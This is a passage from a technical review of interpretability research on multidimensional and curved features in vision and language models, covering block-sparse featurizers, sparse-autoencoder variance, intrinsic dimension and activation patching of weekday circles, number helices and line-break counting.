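where each D contains the b directions of one block and each z is a list of b coordinates. Only a few blocks are active at a time, but an active block can use all its coordinates at no extra sparsity cost. In the simplest version, the featurizer calculates coordinates for every block, keeps the k blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest, and sets the rest to zero. A second version also requires the directions within a block to be perpendicular. A third shrinks every block towards zero and removes those that are too small. With b = 1, the units are single directions again.

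Fel and colleagues derive this form of sparsity from a simple model of the data. Suppose that each block is either off or equally likely to hold any point within a ball, and that the activation contains some random noise. The most probable set of coordinates then minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active blocks)

The penalty counts blocks rather than coordinates. Rotating the axes within a block changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so the individual axes have no special meaning. To interpret a block, the researchers measure how strongly the concept is present by the length of the block's coordinate vector, then apply PCA to the block's contributions to see how the concept varies.

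Most of the results come from DINOv3, a vision model that computes an activation for each small patch of an image. One block is active on arches and arranges their parts from base to top. Another arranges cabbages and cauliflowers, and the points between them correspond to intermediate images. The researchers also found blocks for shadows and lighting, which they checked by rendering twelve objects as a simulated sun changed position. Nobody had to propose a shape for the representation of arches or lighting first, so these findings are less vulnerable to the selection problem than the standard weekday plots.

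The method was also trained on InceptionV1, an older image model with well-known curve detectors. Individual neurons and SAE features each respond to a narrow range of curve orientations. A single block covered the full circle of orientations, which suggests that the separate detectors were parts of one representation.

Fel and colleagues also compared description lengths in DINOv3. When they allowed an error of 20 per cent of the variance, blocks with more than one direction gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level they tried. The results were similar with a 10 per cent error and for all three versions of the method. The best block size was two to four, but it fell as the dictionary grew, so it doesn't directly measure the dimension of a typical concept.

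### The dimension of a typical block

To measure dimension more directly, Fel and colleagues gave each block more directions than it was likely to need and calculated how many it used. Their measure is the stable rank. If λ₁ is the average squared size of a block's coordinates along its strongest axis, λ₂ along the next, and so on, the stable rank is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_b) / λ₁

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun measured the stable rank of blocks, which is 1 for a block that uses only one axis and 16 for a block that uses 16 axes equally. As they increased the block size to 16, the mean stable rank over 32,000 concepts in DINOv3 levelled off near 3, and blocks rarely exceeded 4. They conclude that most concepts in vision models appear to be multidimensional.

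Among these studies, this count comes closest to a census because it covers a whole learned dictionary, without selecting concepts for their familiar order. The arithmetic also supports the word "most" for blocks. If the mean stable rank were exactly 3 and no block exceeded 4, at most a third of the blocks could have a stable rank of 1.

But a block with a stable rank of 3 can have more than three dimensions. Suppose that each axis in a block is two-thirds as strong as the one before it, as measured by λ. The stable rank would be 1.7 for a block of two directions, 2.4 for four, 2.9 for eight and 3.0 for sixteen. It would level off even though every axis was in use, and in the block of sixteen about 30 per cent of the total λ would lie outside the first three axes. The levelling-off therefore shows that a few axes dominate, but the others may still be in use.

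Stable rank also does not measure curvature. The InceptionV1 block represents orientation, which one number specifies. Its three main periodic components each occupy a plane and hold 59, 18 and 12 per cent of its variance. If the largest component is spread evenly over its two axes, each axis holds 29.5 per cent, and the stable rank is about 3.4. The block is therefore a one-dimensional curve that bends through at least six directions, but its stable rank is close to that of a flat cloud spread equally in three directions.

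Flat or filled clouds may be more common than curves. Fel and colleagues describe the activations in a block as usually forming "dense, connected clouds" instead of lines. A dense cloud can contain meaningful variation, as the arch example shows, but it differs from a weekday circle, whose middle is empty. It could also be reducible under the definition of Engels and colleagues, who point out that any multidimensional normal distribution becomes a set of independent coordinates after a suitable rotation. A block with a stable rank of 3 and normally distributed coordinates would therefore count as three one-dimensional features in their scheme and one three-dimensional concept in the newer one.

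### Merged and divided features

A block also needn't correspond to a single concept. Jerpelea and Ananthram built 128 artificial features in a 128-dimensional space, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes, and combined four in each example. They then trained block-sparse featurizers with three directions per block. On average, the best-matching block recovered 77 per cent of a feature's variance, compared with 36 per cent for the best SAE direction, and the block result held up when features tended to occur together. This independently confirms that blocks can recover shapes better than single directions, although the score is lower than the 93 to 97 per cent on the original test data.

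Some blocks contained as many as three separate linear features. Such a block would look three-dimensional even though each concept in it had one dimension. Merging could therefore raise the stable rank, and might partly explain the mean near 3 in DINOv3. The levelling-off is some evidence against large-scale merging, because blocks with room for 16 directions could have held many more features. But it doesn't rule out the merging of two or three features, or of one strong feature with several weaker ones.

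Jerpelea and Ananthram trained one featurizer with blocks of one, two and three directions, hoping that each feature would settle in a block of the right size. But larger blocks tended to have longer coordinate vectors and were selected most of the time, so many straight-line features ended up in three-dimensional blocks. When the researchers corrected for size, single-direction blocks were selected too often. Two other selection rules also failed. A different arrangement would have produced a smaller error, but training didn't reach it. The dimensions of learned blocks may therefore depend partly on which blocks gain an advantage early in training.

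The opposite error also occurred, with some features split between two blocks that each described a different part of the same shape, usually in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A split feature counts as two concepts, and each part can have fewer dimensions than the whole. Splitting happened even when features occurred independently and the number of blocks matched the number of features. Allowing more active blocks made it worse. With four true features per example and eight active blocks, no feature fitted into a single block. In a real model, the true number of active features is unknown, so a researcher can't set k to the correct value.

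A new selection rule reduced the problem by making any two strongly overlapping blocks compete, so that only one can be active on a given example. In the harder simulation, where features were correlated, the rule raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 per cent. But when Jerpelea and Ananthram trained block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3 and CLIP, another vision model, most features were still spread over several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the effect of removing a concept.

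The 32,000 units in the DINOv3 result are therefore blocks, and the model could have more or fewer concepts than that. Merging several concepts into one block makes them look more complex, and splitting one concept across blocks makes it look simpler, so the net bias in the average dimension is unclear. This makes the claim that a typical concept has about three dimensions much less secure than the finding that groups of directions describe this model better than single directions. That finding is fairly secure because both the description lengths and the stable ranks support it.

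### Comparable counts for language models

Vision may also be a favourable case. An object in a photograph changes with its position, orientation, distance and lighting, so a concept such as "arch" has obvious directions of variation. Fel and colleagues connect their result to images being projections of a three-dimensional world. They limit their conclusion to vision models and expect other domains to need different featurizers.

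If a language model mostly represents names and isolated facts, the typical dimension of its blocks could be closer to one. But a block could also contain related names, such as the players on one football team, and appear multidimensional without containing any continuous scale. The average dimension in DINOv3 is therefore a poor guide to what the same method would find in a language model.

Among the studies discussed here, Engels and colleagues come closest to a count. A person recognised an interpretable, irreducible shape, mainly by looking at planes, in three of about 500 inspected clusters in GPT-2-small (0.6 per cent) and two of about 2,000 in Mistral 7B (0.1 per cent). These figures are not directly comparable with the "most concepts" reported for DINOv3, which counts blocks that use more than one direction, whether or not anyone can interpret them and whether or not they are curved.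 The language-model figures probably underestimate the share of multidimensional features, while the DINOv3 figure greatly overestimates the share of feature manifolds.

Researchers could make the two kinds of result comparable by training block-sparse featurizers on a language model's residual stream and applying the separability and mixture indices, extended to more than two dimensions, to every block. They would also need a control made of artificial activations that contain only one-dimensional features, combined as densely and with the same correlations as in the real model. If blocks trained on the control also had a stable rank near 3, that value would be little evidence about the model. If the control blocks had a stable rank close to 1 and the real blocks did not, the case for multidimensional features would be much stronger. A separate test of whether the points in each block lie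 on a thin curve or fill the available space would show how many of those features resemble the known circles and helices.

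## What share of activation variance has been accounted for?

No published study appears to report how much of the total activation variance on ordinary text the named shapes explain in any language model. Measuring this looks feasible with existing methods, by fitting the circles, helices and maps jointly to activations from random web text, subtracting their contribution and calculating how much variance remains. The closest published figures either use a narrower denominator or describe something other than shapes.

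Some of these figures come from *From Correlation to Cause*, which analyses GPT-2-small on a name-prediction task. Others come from Solinsky and Pakhomov's *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70m. *From Correlation to Cause* also quotes a result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026), who trained Claude models to describe activations in words.

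| What reproduces the activations | Model | Share of variance | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six axes of the character-count curve | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 95% | Differences among 150 centroids |
| Fifteen name features | GPT-2-small | 30.7% | One token position in template prompts |
| The full SAE containing those features | GPT-2-small | 99.7% | One token position in template prompts |
| SAEs of several designs | Llama 3.1 8B | about 85% | Activations at layer 19 |
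| SAEs | Pythia-70m | 80–90% | Outputs of single attention and perceptron blocks on web text |
| Written descriptions | Three Claude models | 60–80% | Activations on a text corpus |

Only the character-count figure concerns a named shape, and it is a share of the variance between centroids. Bassi and Tomar defend using centroids by arguing that they capture how a model distinguishes the values of a concept. That is a different aim from measuring the concept's share of the space.

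### Fifteen features for names

The prompts in *From Correlation to Cause* follow the pattern "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the correct continuation is "Mary". They use 16 names, 7 places and 7 objects. The researcher trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the residual stream at layer 9, using the last token of 2,000 such prompts, and tested its reconstructions on 500 others.

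The 99.7 per cent for the full SAE is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompts vary little. If each choice in the template added its own fixed vector to the activation, the two names would contribute 15 dimensions each, the place and the object 6 each, and the order of the names 1. Every activation would then lie in a flat space of at most 43 dimensions. The SAE used about 87 features per prompt, which is more than enough to describe that space.

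Fifteen features account for the 30.7 per cent, all of which respond much more strongly to a name when it is the correct answer than when it is the distractor. These features are individual directions rather than a geometric shape. More of the variance may be interpretable, because the researcher selected features only for names. Some of the rest probably reflects the seven places and seven objects, which might be just as easy to label.

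Keeping only the single strongest feature on each prompt recovers 25 per cent of the variance, and this is a fairer comparison for the fifteen name features than keeping the 20 strongest, which recovers 95 per cent. The 95 per cent figure exaggerates the gap because those 20 features can change from prompt to prompt, while the name features are a fixed set and usually only the one for the correct name is strongly active.

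The share of variance a feature accounts for depends heavily on the choice of text. The fifteen features add about 2 percentage points each. If the 16 names are equally common, each feature is active on about one prompt in sixteen, so it accounts for roughly a third of the variance on those prompts. In ordinary text, it would be active far less often. If "Mary" were the expected recipient at one token in 100,000, and her feature still accounted for a third of the variance there, its share of the total would be about 0.0003 per cent.

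Variance is also a poor guide to how much the model relies on these features. Removing all fifteen reduced the average gap between the correct name's logit and the distractor's from 3.71 to 3.33 (logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities), and the correct name still scored higher on 98.4 per cent of prompts. The researcher concludes that the network has redundant routes to the answer. When the prompts used eight names that the SAE hadn't seen in training, the most active feature was never one of the ten most selective features, but one of three others. A list of interpreted features can therefore be incomplete even for the concept it is meant to cover.

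### Reconstruction and understanding

A list of all 768 coordinates reproduces a GPT-2 activation perfectly without explaining it. An SAE replaces those coordinates with a list of active features, which helps only if people can work out what the features mean. A reconstruction score doesn't measure this, because an unintelligible feature can raise the score as much as a clear one.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with a mixture of factor analysers, the method that divides activation space into regions with their own directions of variation. In its experiments with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B, an average of 75 per cent of the active SAE features were not directly interpretable from the context. Multiplying the remaining 25 per cent by the 85 per cent of variance that SAEs reconstruct would not give the interpretable share of variance, because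 the 25 per cent is a share of features, and those features might be the strongest or the weakest on a token.

The mixture model has the opposite problem, since nearly all of its parts can be labelled while much of the variance remains unexplained. Shafran and colleagues trained one with up to 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large text collection. They used GPT-5-mini, which they had validated against human annotators, to label a sample of the regions and their directions. Both GPT-5-mini and the humans rarely chose "no pattern". But when Bhalla and colleagues trained a mixture model on the same Llama model, it explained only about 55 per cent of the variance.

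Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the labelling step. In their natural language autoencoder, one copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and another copy reconstructs the activation from the text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that these descriptions preserve 60 to 80 per cent of the variance at frontier scale, and that the method has been tried on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

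The 60 to 80 per cent figure is the closest available to a variance share for a frontier model, but it doesn't measure the share captured by particular shapes. The descriptions also contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training doesn't make them rarer. Broad themes are more reliable than details. The figure is therefore the share that passes through readable text, and the share that the text describes correctly could be lower.

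Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes patterns that are best thought of as a subspace rather than a shape, so even knowing their exact share of variance would not help to estimate how much of a model's variance lies on circles or other curves.

### The same score without training

A control by Solinsky and Pakhomov weakens the case for treating variance explained as evidence of learned structure. They trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in Pythia-70m, and in the same network with its initial random weights. The SAEs explained 80 to 90 per cent of the variance in the trained network and "about the same fraction" in the untrained one.

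The result is surprising because random numbers are hard to compress. Solinsky and Pakhomov calculate that if the activations were pure Gaussian noise, an SAE with 8,192 features, 32 of them active, could explain at most about 6.35 per cent of their variance. They attribute the regularity that the SAE exploits to the text. In Pythia's first layer, for example, the perceptron's output depends only on the current token, so it can take at most 50,304 values, one for each token in the vocabulary. Common words recur often, so an SAE can learn the random vector for each one. Later layers mix in information from other tokens, but the frequencies of words and phrases presumably still make the activations predictable.

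A high score is therefore evidence of learned structure only to the extent that it exceeds an untrained network's score. For Pythia-70m, the excess seems to be close to zero. Training still changed what the SAE features did. In sentences such as "the dogs that the woman sees", setting one plural-noun feature to the value it has when the noun is singular moved a later verb-choosing feature about three-quarters of the way towards its own value for a singular noun. In the untrained network, the researchers could see no meaningful pattern connecting prompts, features and outputs.

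The control covers only one very small model and the outputs of individual blocks, not the residual stream, so larger models could behave differently. But the control would be easy to repeat, and without it the 85 per cent figure for Llama 3.1 8B is hard to interpret.

The known shapes should be less vulnerable to this problem if the evidence for them is the order of the points rather than the variance explained. Seven points can be ordered around a circle in 360 ways (ignoring the starting point and direction), so an untrained network would be unlikely to place the days of the week in calendar order. The two leading principal components of any seven centroids explain at least a third of the variance among them, so a plane that explained 40 per cent would be weak evidence of a circle unless the days were also in the right order.

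The preceding text also makes activations predictable. *Priors in Time* (2025) projected the activation at one token onto the activations of the tokens before it, and a window of 500 tokens explained up to 80 per cent of the variance. Some of this would happen by chance, since 500 random vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space explain about 12 per cent of the variance of another random vector. But much of an activation still seems to be information that persists from token to token, perhaps including the topic, language and style. Lists of known shapes mostly cover the values of particular words and numbers, so they may leave out much of this persistent component. The shapes could still account for more than the remaining 20 per cent, because the earlier activations may also contain dates, places and numbers.

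### The unexplained remainder

In 2024, interpretability researchers began to call the part of activations that SAEs fail to explain "dark matter". Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the error into a part that is linearly predictable from the original activation and a part that isn't. If x is the activation and x̂ the reconstruction, such a division can be written as

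x − x̂ = (Ax + b) + r

where the matrix A and the vector b come from a linear regression, and r is whatever the regression can't predict.

Neither r nor the linearly predictable part of the error corresponds to a single kind of missing structure, so r is not the share that belongs to curved features. Suppose an SAE has no features for weekdays, so the whole weekday circle ends up in the error. The circle lies in a plane, and a linear projection can pick out that plane if it doesn't overlap much with other active features. The missing circle would therefore appear mainly in the linearly predictable part. The same would happen if the SAE found every feature but reconstructed each at 90 per cent of its proper strength. If the SAE instead approximated the circle with a few directions, the error would rise and fall between them, and some of it would appear in r.

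Michaud, Gorton and McGrath later examined why the remainder persists as SAEs grow, in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025). Earlier research had suggested that models may have an enormous number of very rare features, or that SAEs may make wrong assumptions about how models represent things. The paper shows how these two explanations could be connected, with curved features possibly using up the directions that an SAE needs for rare features.

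They treat training as a problem of dividing N directions among features. If feature i is active on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and receives nᵢ directions, the total loss is

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on feature i. A feature with one fixed value needs one direction, and additional directions are useless. An SAE facing only such features would learn the N most common ones. But tiling a circle with extra directions can keep reducing the loss, so the SAE may gain more from dividing a common circle more finely than from learning a rare feature.

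The outcome depends on two rates. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α) and that the loss on a feature falls as n^−β. When β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. When β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so doubling the dictionary increases the number of features found by about 62 per cent. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others needed a single direction. An SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features and used the other 97 million or so to represent the manifold. Reconstruction kept improving, but most of the added capacity only described one concept more precisely.

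Michaud and colleagues say it is unresolved whether real SAEs behave like this. They obtained a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, whose points are all the same distance from the centre. When they let the distance vary, as it would if a feature could be weak or strong, adding directions stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension. Engels and colleagues saw this kind of variation in the real weekday circle, which makes extreme tiling less likely. Michaud and colleagues think this variation is probably the strongest argument against their worry, though they don't know how ripples in a curve would affect it.

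The estimate of α is less certain. The researchers ranked the features of two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B by how often they were active, measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope equals −(1+α), so these slopes apparently give negative values of α, −0.43 and −0.26. Any positive β would then exceed α, and the SAE would be in the harmless regime. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, gives an α of 0.07 to 0.34, which is above 0.05 but only slightly at the low end.

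Direct inspection shows little sign of massive tiling either. If thousands of directions covered one low-dimensional manifold, many would be almost parallel. In some of the Gemma SAEs, only 10 to 100 directions had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE that Michaud and colleagues checked, those neighbours were never active. Bhalla and colleagues later found dilution in SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which supports a moderate amount of tiling, but far less than in the simulation.

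If tiling doesn't explain the remaining variance, rare features could still account for much of it. In the harmless regime with a positive α, the loss falls as N^−α. Halving the loss takes four times as many directions if α is 0.5, but about 20,000 times as many if α is 0.07. Current estimates of α are too uncertain to tell whether the unexplained variance is a modest gap or one that no practical SAE will close.

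### Intrinsic dimension and local curvature

Some researchers measure the shape of the whole cloud of activations without dividing it into features. The intrinsic dimension of the cloud is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimated it from the distances between neighbouring points. On a smooth k-dimensional set, the number of neighbours within a small distance r grows as rᵏ. It follows that the ratio of the distances to a point's second-nearest and nearest neighbours exceeds m with probability m^−k. In two dimensions, the median ratio is 1.41. In twenty, it is only 1.04, because most neighbours are nearly the same distance away. With n points and ratios μᵢ, the estimate is

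k = n / Σ log μᵢ

Mabrok applied this to about 1,800 activations per layer, taken from Wikipedia text. In all six models, the estimate rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell.

| Model | Dimensions | Peak intrinsic dimension | Share of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 2.5% |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 2.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 2.8% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 1.3% |
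| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 1.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 1.1% |

A second estimator gave peaks of 23 to 30. These percentages are shares of the number of dimensions, not of variance, and they don't mean that 20 directions are enough to describe the activations. Quemy's models needed 70 to 90 per cent of their dimensions to keep perplexity close to normal. Both findings can be true if the activations vary in only about 20 directions near any one point, but those directions differ from one part of the space to another.

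Curved features could produce this pattern, but so could the single-direction features of the linear representation hypothesis. If 20 such features are active on a token and vary independently in strength, the activations around that token form a flat, 20-dimensional piece. A token with a different set of active features lies on a different flat piece, and together the pieces can span the whole space. A low intrinsic dimension is therefore no evidence for circles or helices in particular.

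The estimates also use few points. If 1,800 points filled a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the nearest neighbour of a point at the centre would typically be about 69 per cent of the way to the edge. Halving that distance would take about a million times as many points. Estimates from small samples tend to be too low when the dimension is high, so the true values may be larger. The estimates also depend on where in a text the tokens come from, since *Priors in Time* finds that intrinsic dimension rises steadily with position.

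Mabrok measured curvature by taking each activation's nearest neighbours, finding the flat subspace that fits them best and calculating the share of their variance outside it. The share was on the order of 0.00001 at every layer, which he interprets as local flatness. This is compatible with a curved shape, for the same reason that a small field looks flat on a round planet. For points spread evenly over a short arc that extends an angle θ to either side of its midpoint, the share of variance off the tangent line is approximately

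θ² / 15

with θ in radians. An arc of 1 degree to either side gives 0.00002, and one of 10 degrees gives 0.002. Over the full circle, the best line misses half the variance. The curvature shows up in how the tangent direction turns from one neighbourhood to the next. Mabrok also measured this turning and found that it stayed bounded across layers, which rules out sharp folds but not gradual bending.

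The low values may not even establish local flatness. A small enough set of points always fits a flat subspace exactly, as the seven weekday centroids do, so the test is informative only when each neighbourhood contains many more points than the fitted subspace has dimensions. In a 20-dimensional cloud of 1,800 points, such neighbourhoods would span much of the cloud, and a share of 0.00001 would imply that the cloud was almost flat over long distances. A few outlier coordinates that hold nearly all the variance could also produce a share this low. Repeating the measurement with more points, larger neighbourhoods and the outlier coordinates removed would help separate these explanations.

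## How much of a model's behaviour runs through these shapes?

A shape's share of the variance is weak evidence of whether the model uses it, so researchers also change activations while the model runs and observe the output. The usual method is activation patching. Suppose a model completes "Two days from Monday is" with "Wednesday". A researcher runs the prompt again but replaces the activation at "Monday" with one from a prompt about Friday. If the answer changes to "Sunday", that activation carried the information about the day. Replacing only the part that lies on a circle tests whether the circle is enough to change the answer, and deleting only that part tests whether the model needs it. Both kinds of experiment have worked for several known shapes, though mostly on narrow tasks with answers known in advance.

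### Moving a weekday around its circle

Engels and colleagues tested calendar arithmetic with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Seven days with seven offsets give 49 prompts, and twelve months with twelve offsets give 144. They took the highest-scoring weekday or month as the model's answer.

| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
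| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles and performs no better than chance, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it.

For Mistral and Llama, the researchers reduced the activations at the day's token to five principal components and trained a linear map from these to a plane where the days lie on a unit circle. To replace the original day with another, they set the activation to

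x* = x̄ + Q(c′ − c̄)

where x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts, c̄ is its position in the plane, c′ is the new day's point on the circle, and Q converts a movement in the plane into a movement in activation space. This discards everything specific to the original prompt at that token and puts back only a point on the circle. They did this for every possible replacement, which gave 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

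In the early layers, patching the circle had almost the same effect as substituting the entire activation. It also usually outperformed substituting the five principal components, but that comparison favours the circle because the circle patch replaced the rest of the activation with an average, while the five-component patch left it unchanged, so traces of the original day could remain. The comparison with the entire activation is more informative. It shows that, within one template, two coordinates are enough to convey the day in the prompt to the later layers.

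Engels and colleagues also tried the plane that their SAE search had found, which is a useful check because the search used no weekday labels. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit was on average 2.01 above the original's, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted to the labels. At these gaps, the new answer is about 7 and 13 times as probable as the original, respectively. When they applied the two layer-8 planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still worked, with a gap of 2.32, but the fitted plane did not.

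In a further test, they moved the point to many positions inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. We would expect this if the model adds days by rotating the point. A simpler explanation is that later layers compare the point with seven fixed directions, one per day, and choose the best match, which also depends only on the angle. The patching experiments show that the circle identifies the day, but not how the model does the sum.

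### The number helix and addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a procedure for how models compute the sum itself. They gave three models all 10,000 problems a + b, with a and b whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5 per cent of them, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent. They then fitted their helix (a straight line plus circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100) to the activation at the token for a.

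To test the fit, they ran a problem with a different first number, a′ + b, and replaced the activation for a′ with the helix's prediction for a. They measured how much this raised the logit of the answer to a + b, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts that the model could answer. They compared the helix with the real activation for a, with its first nine principal components, and with a polynomial in a. The helix also has nine terms, although one of them, sin(2πa/2), is zero for every whole number. These are the results at the best layer for each fit:

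| Task | Real activation | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86 per cent of the effect of the real activation, while the principal components recover 74 per cent. The helix does better even though it explains less of the variance, since by construction the principal components explain at least as much as any other flat nine-dimensional description. Its share of behaviour is therefore larger than its share of variance would suggest. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result.

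The other tasks show that the helix isn't a complete account of how these models represent numbers. It does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation. The equation result is the most surprising, because the model only has to repeat the number a, yet the helix recovers just 68 per cent of the effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the representation may contain further structure that the models use for other tasks.

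Their proposed procedure for addition, the "Clock" algorithm, takes its name from earlier work on small transformers. Each period T works like a dial on which the number a has the angle 2πa/T, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 27 + 15, the dial with a period of 10 puts 27 at 252 degrees and 15 at 180 degrees. The total, 432 degrees, is the same position as 72 degrees, so the last digit is 2. The dial with a period of 100 gives 97.2 + 54 = 151.2 degrees, which corresponds to 42. That dial would be enough if the angles were exact, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. They are 36 degrees apart on the dial with a period of 10, so it can correct small errors.

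When GPT-J adds a and b, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Twenty of the 448 attention heads account for 84 per cent of the heads' combined effect, and 11 of the 28 MLPs account for 95 per cent of theirs. At some layers, the nine-term helix for a + b describes the last token's representation better than 27 principal components do.

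The missing step is the addition of the angles. A network could do it with the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in GPT-J. Small transformers sometimes use a different method for modular addition, so the presence of a helix for the answer doesn't settle which method produced it. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, even though Llama was by far the best at addition.

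### Line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed account of a shape in use comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older production model, determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. In their main example, the width is 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the likely next word is "aluminum". With its leading space and full stop, the word needs ten characters and only eight remain, so the model breaks the line. It has to compute all of these numbers from the tokens.

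The calculation has four main steps:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The result is a position on the rippled, roughly six-dimensional curve for character count.
2. Other heads compare this position with the width of earlier lines, which the model represents on a similar curve at each line-break token.
3. The outputs of these heads add up to a third curve, for the number of characters remaining. Two dimensions hold 92 per cent of its variance.
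4. Near the end of the network, the length of the next word and the number of characters remaining lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

The second step shows why a curve is useful. An attention head compares two vectors by taking their dot product. If the count and the width were each represented by distance along a straight line, the dot product would grow with the count, with no distinct change near the end of a line. On a curve, the head can rotate one representation relative to the other so that the product peaks when the count is slightly below the width. A single head can't measure the gap precisely; one, for example, gives about the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17. The model combines several heads with different offsets, which together distinguish the whole range.

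To test whether the model needs the character-count curve, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the curve's subspace at one early layer and, as a control, a random subspace of the same size. Deleting the curve's subspace raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring layers. Changing only the part of the activation in the curve's six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

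The researchers also tested the account without editing any activations. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also respond to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one, which had a probability of 0.79 without the string. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect, and those that drew away more attention tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers used what they knew about the heads to find an input that caused the error.

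Even here, the shapes explain only part of the decision. When applied to real text, the flat boundary in the last step separated line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen line break scores higher than a randomly chosen other token, so guessing gives 0.5.) The model also has to predict the word "aluminum", and Gurnee and colleagues used individual dictionary features instead of geometry for such semantic steps. They did not study how the model estimates the width from several earlier lines, or what it does when several next words of different lengths are plausible.

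Similar structures seem to exist elsewhere. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) cites Sinii and Balagansky, who found helical counting manifolds in other open-weight models, and Dunefsky and colleagues, who studied similar helical circuitry in a countdown task.

### Steering along a curve

If a model uses a curve, moving an activation along it should produce more natural outputs than moving it in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. The model answered questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?". The researchers averaged the layer-28 activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities.

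They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the first curve or in a straight line between its ends. At each step, they measured how far the output probabilities were from the second curve, which represents the model's normal outputs. They call the accumulated distance the path's energy, and lower energy means more natural behaviour.

| Concept | Energy, straight line | Energy, along the curve |
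|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the energy was 2.8 times lower along the curve than along the straight line. On a curved path from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle it sometimes went mostly to unrelated words.

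Some of this advantage comes from how the experiment works. The fitted curve passes through the average activation for "Tuesday", and substituting that activation near the end of the network should produce the answer "Tuesday" even if the curve between the averages is meaningless. Layer 28 is also only a few layers from the output of a 32-layer model, so the activations may resemble the output probabilities simply because little computation remains. A path of straight segments between neighbouring averages would be a stricter baseline than one straight line, because it would separate the benefit of passing through the averages for the intermediate days from the benefit of following a smooth curve.

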